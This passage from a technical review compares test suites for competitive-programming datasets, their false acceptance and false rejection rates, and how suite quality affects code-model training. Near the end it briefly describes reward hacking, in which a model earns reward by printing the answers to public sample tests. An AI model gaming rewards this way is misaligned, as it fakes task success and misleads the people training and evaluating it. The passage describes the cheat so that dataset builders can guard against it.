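Running programs can take more computation than writing tests. Klear-CodeTest runs two solutions on 100 inputs, or about 200 runs per problem in each round. CodeContests-O has about 900 submissions per problem, so judging them all on 40 tests takes up to 36,000 runs per problem, or about 420 million per round for the whole dataset. The real number is lower if the judge stops at a program's first failure. For comparison, Wang and colleagues' whole measurement took about 300 million runs. The CodeContests-O team names the amount of computation as the main limitation of its method.

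### AutoCode's comparison

Zhou and colleagues compared five suites on the same programs. They took the 7,538 problems that CodeContests, CodeContests+, TACO and HardTests all contain and drew 13 correct and 13 incorrect human submissions for each, 195,988 in all. AutoCode built its suites with OpenAI's o3 and didn't use submissions as feedback.

| Suite | Agreement with official verdicts | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
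|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 72.9% | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 79.9% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 80.7% | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 81.0% | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 91.1% | 3.7% | 14.1% |

Every suite rejects correct programs more often than it accepts wrong ones. Among the four older suites, those that reject more correct programs accept fewer wrong ones. AutoCode roughly halves both error rates.

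Zhou and colleagues also tested AutoCode on 720 recent Codeforces problems, unfiltered and so including interactive ones. GPT-5 built the tests, and language models wrote the programs, 33 per problem. Agreement rose to 98.7%, with 1.3% of wrong programs accepted and 1.2% of correct ones rejected. The paper's abstract compares agreement near 99% for AutoCode with under 81% for HardTests, but those figures come from different benchmarks. When both were tested on the same programs, AutoCode led by 10 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues could not run the older methods on the 720 problems because their generation code was not public.

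Only a quarter of the programs in the second test were correct, which favors a suite that makes most of its errors on correct programs. With AutoCode's error rates from the first test, that mix would give 93.7% agreement. The remaining 5 points must come from the newer model, the problems or the programs.

AutoCode agreed with Codeforces on all 33 programs for 85.6% of the 720 problems. Its roughly 310 wrong verdicts all fell in the other 104 or so problems, an average of about three each.

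Removing any one generator strategy or selection step changed the error rates by at most 0.4 points. The wording of the instructions had the largest effect. Without what the paper calls prompt optimization, false rejections rose from 1.2% to 2.9% and agreement fell to 98.0%. With a model as strong as GPT-5, most of the quality apparently comes from the basic design and clear instructions, and the individual safeguards add little on average.

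### The same suites measured by four teams

Other teams have measured the older suites too, and their results differ enormously. This table gives the share of correct human submissions that each suite rejected, according to four teams:

| Suite | Zhou and colleagues | *CodeContests-O* | *CodeHacker*, ordinary problems | *CodeHacker*, special-judge problems | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
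| CodeContests | 46.3% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 15.3% | 13.7% |
| TACO | 26.9% | – | 3.5% | 17.3% | 19.2% |
| HardTests | 25.8% | 31.9% | 1.7% | 13.4% | 7.0% |
| CodeContests+ | 31.6% | 14.3% to 16.2% | 4.0% | 3.4% | – |

HardTests rejects 2% or 32% of correct programs, depending on which team measured it. The ranking also changes, with CodeContests the worst suite in the first column and the best in the third, where it accepts 98.96% of correct programs. A team can therefore make almost any of these suites look good or bad without misreporting anything, and each team's new suite came out best overall in its own test.

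In the CodeHacker measurement, CodeContests has a low rate of false rejections but many false acceptances, 23.7% on ordinary problems and 22.3% on those with a special judge. The false acceptance rates are 20.8% and 24.6% for HardTests, 16.3% and 14.5% for TACO, and 14.3% and 16.0% for CodeContests+. On ordinary problems, the suites with more false rejections also catch more wrong programs, which fits the paper's view that stricter tests expose bugs in accepted programs.

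### Why the figures disagree

The teams ran the tests under very different conditions:

| Team | Programs | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Random human submissions from CodeContests | Describe no filtering of programs |
| CodeContests-O | All human submissions that survived a filter | Removed programs that failed to run, and "correct" ones that failed the public tests |
| CodeHacker | C++ only | Removed illegal inputs, copied Codeforces' Windows compilers, repaired the checkers |
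| He and colleagues | Python submissions to 800 Codeforces problems | Weighted difficulty levels equally |

CodeContests+ averages 373 correct submissions per problem and CodeContests-O averages 309 on almost the same problems, so the filter in CodeContests-O removed about 17% of the programs that official judges had accepted. Those programs would not run in the team's sandbox, or failed tests that are usually just the samples in the statement. Without the filter, even a perfect test suite would have appeared to reject roughly 17% of correct programs.

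Klear-CodeTest had the same difficulty when it ran Python 3 solutions to 8,234 CodeContests problems on the public tests alone. Solutions passed for 6,851 problems in Firejail, a widely used sandbox, and for 7,058 in the project's own sandbox. The programs and tests were the same, so the sandbox alone changed the result for at least 207 problems. Solutions to about one problem in seven failed even in the project's own sandbox. Old submissions can depend on a particular compiler or language version, a lenient judge, or a time limit that suited the original machines.

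AutoCode's 14.1% is close to the share of correct programs that failed public tests in the other two studies, so tests may have caused only a small part of it. The fall to 1.2% on recent problems, where models had just written the programs, also suggests this, though the switch from o3 to GPT-5 probably lowered the figure too.

The submissions used to score CodeContests-O also guided its tests, but this overlap matters less. Before any feedback from submissions, its suite had a TPR of 86.04% and a TNR of 89.42%, so the overlap can account for at most the later gains of 3.3 points in TPR and 1.5 in TNR.

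### Where the false rejections come from

CodeHacker found that 99.66% of the inputs in CodeContests+ are legal. Repairing the suite's validators and checkers raised its TPR by only 1.3 points on special-judge problems, so faults in them can't explain why Zhou and colleagues saw it reject 31.6% of correct programs. Most of those rejections must come from how the programs were run and how their outputs were compared. Zhou and colleagues don't specify which checkers they used for the older suites. If they compared outputs as text, problems with several right answers could account for many of the rejections.

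For the original CodeContests, the faults in the suite itself are large. Suppose a share s of all programs, right or wrong, fail for reasons unrelated to their correctness. The observed rates are then

$$\text{TPR} = (1-s)\,\text{TPR}_0, \qquad 1 - \text{TNR} = (1-s)(1-\text{TNR}_0),$$

where TPR₀ and TNR₀ are the rates without those failures. CodeHacker's cleaned-up figures give a TPR₀ of about 95.4% and a TNR₀ of about 76.7% if a quarter of the problems need a special judge. To get from there to Zhou and colleagues' TPR of 53.7%, s has to be 44%. That is close to the 40% or so of problems on which Wang and colleagues found that the suite rejects nearly everything. The formula also predicts that the share of wrong programs accepted should fall from 23.3% to 13.1%. It actually fell to 7.7%, so arbitrary failures explain about two thirds of the apparent strictness of CodeContests. The rest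 may come from wrong programs being more fragile than correct ones, or from the different problems in the two samples.

If four in ten problems have a TPR of at most 0.1, the average TPR over all problems can't exceed about 65%. *CodeContests-O* reports 85.2% for the same tests. Unless that paper averaged differently, filtering the programs and adding checkers must have raised the average by at least 20 points without changing any inputs.

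Illegal inputs are still a real cause of low TPR, but the experiments rarely isolate their effect. CodeHacker removed them from CodeContests, used only C++ and matched the compilers at the same time, so we can't tell from its 98.96% how much each step contributed. Only about 2.7% of HardTests' inputs are illegal, but with 39 tests per problem, that averages one per problem. If they were spread at random, about two thirds of its suites would contain at least one. CodeContests-O instead attributes HardTests' low TPR to its concentration on edge cases. This is doubtful because a legal edge case with the right expected output can't make a correct program fail, and HardTests accepts 98.3% of correct programs on ordinary problems once the illegal inputs are removed.

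Correct programs are rejected on special-judge problems for another reason. In CodeHacker's test, the three older suites used legal inputs, repaired checkers and the same compilers, but still rejected 13% to 17% of correct programs on these problems, while CodeContests+ rejected 3.4%. The main remaining difference is the stored answers, which can decide the verdict when a problem asks for the best answer. The older suites' formats may also not match the repaired checkers, which were adapted from those of CodeContests+.

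A dataset builder can separate most of these causes by running the accepted submissions on the sample tests first, then on the generated tests. A failure on the samples suggests a problem with the compiler, the sandbox or the checker, since the sample inputs are legal and their answers are right. Programs that pass the samples but fail a generated test are the ones worth showing to the model that wrote the generator. CodeContests-O filters its pool in this order, which may be one reason its feedback removed false rejections so quickly.

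## What better tests do for training

A contestant can appeal a wrong verdict, but training uses it to update the model. The harm depends on which programs the update makes the model more or less likely to write.

### What each error teaches

After a false acceptance, the model is more likely to write the same wrong program again. Over thousands of problems with small test inputs, it learns to use slow methods, as the Meta team's experiment with small and large inputs showed.

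When a test suite rejects a correct program, training can make the sound reasoning behind it slightly less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and the suite rejects one of them. By DeepSeek's formula, the three that pass get an advantage of +2.08 each, while the rejected one gets −0.48, the same as the 12 wrong programs.

On problems that the model can barely solve, false rejections mostly waste computation, while false acceptances teach the model mistakes. If only one of the 16 attempts is correct and the suite rejects it, the model learns nothing. If all 16 are wrong and the suite accepts one, that program gets the largest advantage the formula allows, and no correct program offsets it.

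False rejections can also teach a model arbitrary preferences if they consistently affect some kinds of correct programs more than others. When a problem accepts several orders but the judge compares each output with a single stored one, a program that uses a queue, as the stored solution did, passes more often than an equally correct depth-first search. The model then learns to prefer queues.

A test suite that rejects every solution gives no training signal. Three of the teams below trained with DAPO, a variant of DeepSeek's method that skips problems on which every attempt gets the same reward, so for them such problems waste computing time but do not distort training.

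### LiveCodeBench

These experiments usually use LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of problems from contest sites such as AtCoder, sorted into easy, medium and hard. Its maintainers add problems from new contests, so researchers can choose ones that are newer than a model's training data. Wang and colleagues count 1,055 problems, but most teams use only problems from a shorter period. In Zheng and colleagues' ScaleBox experiments, version 5 has 279 problems from August 2024 to February 2025, and version 6 has 170 from January to April 2025.

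Papers report scores as pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, or pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Results from different papers are not comparable. For example, before any extra training, Qwen3-4B scored 54.1% in *Klear-CodeTest* and 38.48% in the experiments by He and colleagues, who used only 105 problems and asked for solutions in C++.

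LiveCodeBench's tests have weaknesses too. According to Wang and colleagues, it has no custom checkers, so it can't properly measure improvement on problems with several right answers. When *CodeHacker* added stricter tests to a different benchmark, models' scores fell by 1.7 to 3.5 points. Many of the gains below are about that size, so stricter tests might change them.

Scores also vary by chance. Each of 279 problems is worth 0.36 points, and a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Averaging over many attempts reduces this noise but not the variation between training runs, which can be measured only by repeating the training. The Meta team averaged three runs, whereas the comparisons below give one score for each set of tests.

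### Old tests against new ones

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and first fine-tuned it on examples of reasoning. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on either CodeContests or CodeContests+ and averaged 15 attempts per problem on LiveCodeBench:

| Tests used in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 95.8% | 78.6% | 32.9% |
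| CodeContests+ | 96.5% | 81.2% | 34.0% |

The new tests did better at every level, by 0.7, 2.6 and 1.1 points. These gains are small, considering that the original tests rejected almost every correct program for about 40% of problems. One likely reason is that a broken problem mostly wastes time, and the remaining problems were enough to train on.

It is unclear whether the two models trained on the same problems. Wang and colleagues write that they used the same set of problems for both datasets, so that only the tests differed. Elsewhere they write that they compared the original CodeContests with a filtered subset of CodeContests+, containing only problems with a TPR and a TNR of at least 0.9. If only CodeContests+ was filtered, some of the gain may come from dropping bad problems. The result would still be useful to dataset builders, but it would not measure the value of better tests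 for the same problem.

He et al. controlled the choice of problems more clearly by training Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems that appear in both TACO and HardTests, with the same settings and an all-or-nothing reward. For each run, they kept the version of the model with the highest validation reward in the first 100 steps.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Problems solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
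| Before training | 38.48% | 56.19% | 59 of 105 |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 36.95% | 57.14% | 60 of 105 |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.42% | 64.76% | 68 of 105 |

The difference in pass@1 is only 2.47 points, or about two and a half problems. The model trained with TACO's tests ended up slightly worse than it started, which could be because bad rewards do harm, but the drop is small enough to be luck. The eight extra problems at pass@10 are stronger evidence. They suggest that training with the better tests helped the model solve more problems within ten attempts, without making its typical attempt much better.

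HardTests also reports a generally higher validation reward when training with its tests, and takes this as a sign that they provide better rewards. If each run used its own tests for validation, the curves are hard to compare, because a suite that rejects fewer correct programs gives a higher reward for the same set of programs.

*Klear-CodeTest* compared training on its new tests with training on existing ones, using the same model but this time with long reasoning switched on. Pass@1 on version 5 was 54.1% before training, 57.3% after 65 steps with the old tests and 59.1% after 65 steps with the new ones. On hard problems, the corresponding scores were 21.5%, 26.0% and 27.5%. Overall, training with the old tests gained 3.2 points, and the new tests added another 1.8.

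The two groups differed in their problems as well as their tests. For each group, the team had the model attempt the problems, removed those it never solved according to that group's tests, and kept 3,000. A problem whose old tests rejected all correct programs would drop out of the old group but could stay in the new one. This filter probably made the old tests look better than they would have without it, since it removed the problems with the most broken tests. Both groups used 16 tests per problem, so the number of tests doesn't explain the difference.

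The largest reported gain comes from *CodeContests-O*. Its team took Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned it on worked solutions to Codeforces problems, and then ran reinforcement learning with each of several datasets. The table adds the Youden index J, calculated from that paper's own TPR and TNR for each suite:

| Tests used in training | J | Pass@1 on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | – | 25.05% |
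| HardTests | 0.57 | 26.54% |
| CodeContests | 0.67 | 27.10% |
| CodeContests+, smallest release | 0.72 | 26.52% |
| CodeContests+, largest release | 0.73 | 29.61% |
| CodeContests-O | 0.80 | 34.57% |

The paper's headline gain of 9.52 points is the difference between the last row and the first, so it includes the benefit of doing any reinforcement learning. The gain is 7.47 points over the original CodeContests tests and 4.96 points over the largest CodeContests+ release.

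Suites with a higher J mostly gave better models, although the smallest CodeContests+ release did slightly worse than the original tests, unlike in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The gains are also larger than theirs. One explanation is that a weaker model gets more of its rewards from false acceptances, so better tests correct more of them. Some of the improvement may also be recovery of lost ability, since the fine-tuned model used as the starting point scored 4.28 points below Qwen's general-purpose version of the same model. Scores on hard problems rose only from 0.61% to 2.45%, still below the general-purpose version's 2.70%.

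In *PaCoRe*, a 30-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 66.0% to 74.0% after a short period of reinforcement learning on the project's data. That data had carefully checked tests, but the team had also selected the problems for difficulty and included mathematics. No model was trained on the same problems with worse tests, so it is unknown how much the tests contributed to the gain.

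### Filtering examples for fine-tuning

Tests can also select examples for ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. In rejection sampling, the model generates the answers and the tests filter out the bad ones. He and colleagues sampled five answers per problem from Qwen3-4B and kept the 4,989 problems with at least one answer that passed HardTests and at least one that failed. They then made three training sets with one answer per problem, using passing answers in the first, failing answers in the second and randomly chosen answers in the third.

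| Answers used for fine-tuning | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| Failing | 34.00% | 54.92% |
| Random | 32.75% | 57.14% |
| Passing | 36.00% | 60.00% |

Even fine-tuning on the passing answers lowered pass@1 by about 2.5 points, although it raised pass@10 by 3.8. Perhaps imitating a single answer to each problem made the model's attempts more varied but less reliable on average. Good tests therefore made this kind of fine-tuning less harmful, but not clearly successful.

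The random set mixes passing and failing answers, so its pass@1 should fall between those of the other two sets, but it is 1.25 points below that of the failing set. This gap gives a rough idea of the noise on 105 problems, and it is about half the pass@1 difference between HardTests and TACO in the reinforcement learning experiment.

Replacing every correct answer with a wrong one lowered pass@1 by only 2 points and pass@10 by 5. A wrong program can come with mostly sensible reasoning, and a model trained by imitation learns that reasoning too. Reinforcement learning may be more sensitive to wrong verdicts, because the verdicts determine which attempts the model moves towards or away from.

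### Changing one kind of error

In the comparisons above, the new tests changed both error rates at once, so the results don't show whether a model gained because fewer wrong programs passed or because fewer correct ones failed. Two other experiments come closer to separating these effects.

*CodeHacker* mainly changed false acceptances. Its hacks made CodeContests+ reject many more wrong programs and hardly any more correct ones. The team trained Qwen3-4B with and without the hacks and tested it on 287 AtCoder problems from LiveCodeBench. The training problems all came from Codeforces, so the model could not have seen the test problems during this training. Converted from percentages to whole problems, the results on one attempt were:

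| Model | Easy (67) | Medium (68) | Hard (152) | All (287) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61 | 43 | 18 | 122 |
| Trained with CodeContests+ | 63 | 40 | 23 | 126 |
| Trained with CodeContests+ and hacks | 63 | 45 | 26 | 134 |

The hacks added eight problems, or 2.8 points. With five attempts per problem, the totals were 153, 157 and 163, so the hacks added six. The direction is encouraging, but the differences are small. If there were 100 problems that each model solves half the time, repeating the test would typically change one model's total by about five and the difference between two models by about seven. The model also appeared to solve three fewer medium problems after training with the ordinary tests, which is probably the same kind of noise.

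ScaleBox targeted false rejections. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same Python problems and test inputs under two grading methods. One compared outputs with the stored answers, and the other added special judges written by a model. A judge ran only when the comparison failed, so it could turn a rejection into an acceptance but not the reverse.

They trained on all 26,000 problems and, separately, on the 1,200 where even the known solution failed the comparison. The scores are pass@1, averaged over four attempts per problem:

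| Training set | Judging | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | – | 25.09% | 27.21% |
| 1,200 problems | Comparison only | 27.24% | 27.94% |
| 1,200 problems | With special judges | 33.15% | 32.35% |
| 26,000 problems | Comparison only | 37.19% | 34.12% |
| 26,000 problems | With special judges | 38.17% | 36.03% |

On the small set, where false rejections were nearly universal, the judges added 5.91 and 4.41 points. On the full set they added 0.98 and 1.91 points, or 11 more successes in 1,116 attempts and 13 more in 680. The smaller effect makes sense because nearly nine in ten problems in the full set needed no judge, so the model could learn from those anyway. Zheng and colleagues suggest that accurate judging on the special problems also improves reasoning on ordinary ones. That is plausible, but confirming gains of this size requires repeated training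 runs.

This experiment does not isolate false rejections perfectly either, because DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the special judges, and its judges sometimes accept wrong programs. Using them removed many false rejections but added some false acceptances, and the model still improved.

*CodeContests-O* reports that HardTests and the largest CodeContests+ release reject almost the same share of wrong programs, but HardTests' acceptance rate for correct programs is 16 percentage points lower. The model trained with HardTests scored 3.07 points lower than the one trained with CodeContests+. False rejections seem to explain the lower score, but the comparison is rough because HardTests covers a different collection of problems, and other teams measured far fewer false rejections in it.

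The other comparison is between the smallest and largest releases of CodeContests+, which share the same problems and generators. The largest rejects slightly more of the wrong programs and slightly more of the correct ones, and the model trained on it scored 3.09 points higher. Catching more wrong programs seems to have been worth the extra false rejections here. This doesn't show that false acceptances are always worse than false rejections, because both differences in rejection rates are small and the score gain could be partly luck.

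### Partial credit

So far the rewards have mostly been all-or-nothing. *PaCoRe* reports that partial credit works better but gives no figures. It used carefully checked tests, so the result may not hold for weaker suites.

Partial credit changes what a faulty test costs. Take a problem with 20 tests and three programs: a correct one, one with a bug that a single test catches, and one that always crashes. They earn:

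| Condition of the suite | Reward | Correct | One bug | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 tests are sound | All-or-nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Share of tests | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| One other test fails every program | All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Share of tests | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| No test catches the bug | All-or-nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | Share of tests | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, one illegal input that no program can pass gives every program a score of zero, so the scores can't separate correct programs from wrong ones. With partial credit, the correct program loses 0.05 and still ranks first. Partial credit doesn't help when the suite lacks the test that would catch a wrong program's bug, because that program gets full marks under both rules.

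Partial credit also helps less when the fault affects the whole suite. If a text comparison accepts only one order for each graph, a correct program for the ordering problem may fail 18 of 20 tests and score 0.1. A wrong program that happens to print the stored order on three small graphs scores higher.

Partial credit rewards programs that are nearly right. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are correct, 11 have the same bug and 1 crashes. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the buggy programs get no more reward than the one that crashes. With partial credit, DeepSeek's formula gives the correct programs +0.41, the buggy ones +0.20 and the crashing one −3.86, so training encourages each buggy program about half as strongly as each correct one. This may help a model that mostly crashes, but for a model that already gets most details right, it weakens the pressure to fix the last mistake.

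Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify timing noise, and it also amplifies small partial scores. If 15 attempts earn nothing and one earns 0.1, that one gets the same advantage as a lone correct program would under the all-or-nothing rule. PaCoRe used a different training method, so this arithmetic doesn't carry over directly to its experiment.

A model can earn that 0.1 by printing the answers to the public tests, the cheat that worried Together AI. *Klear-CodeTest* guarded against it by removing problems whose only public test appears in the statement. With partial credit, the cheat earns reward on every problem whose scored tests include the samples, so a dataset builder would have to leave the samples out of the reward.
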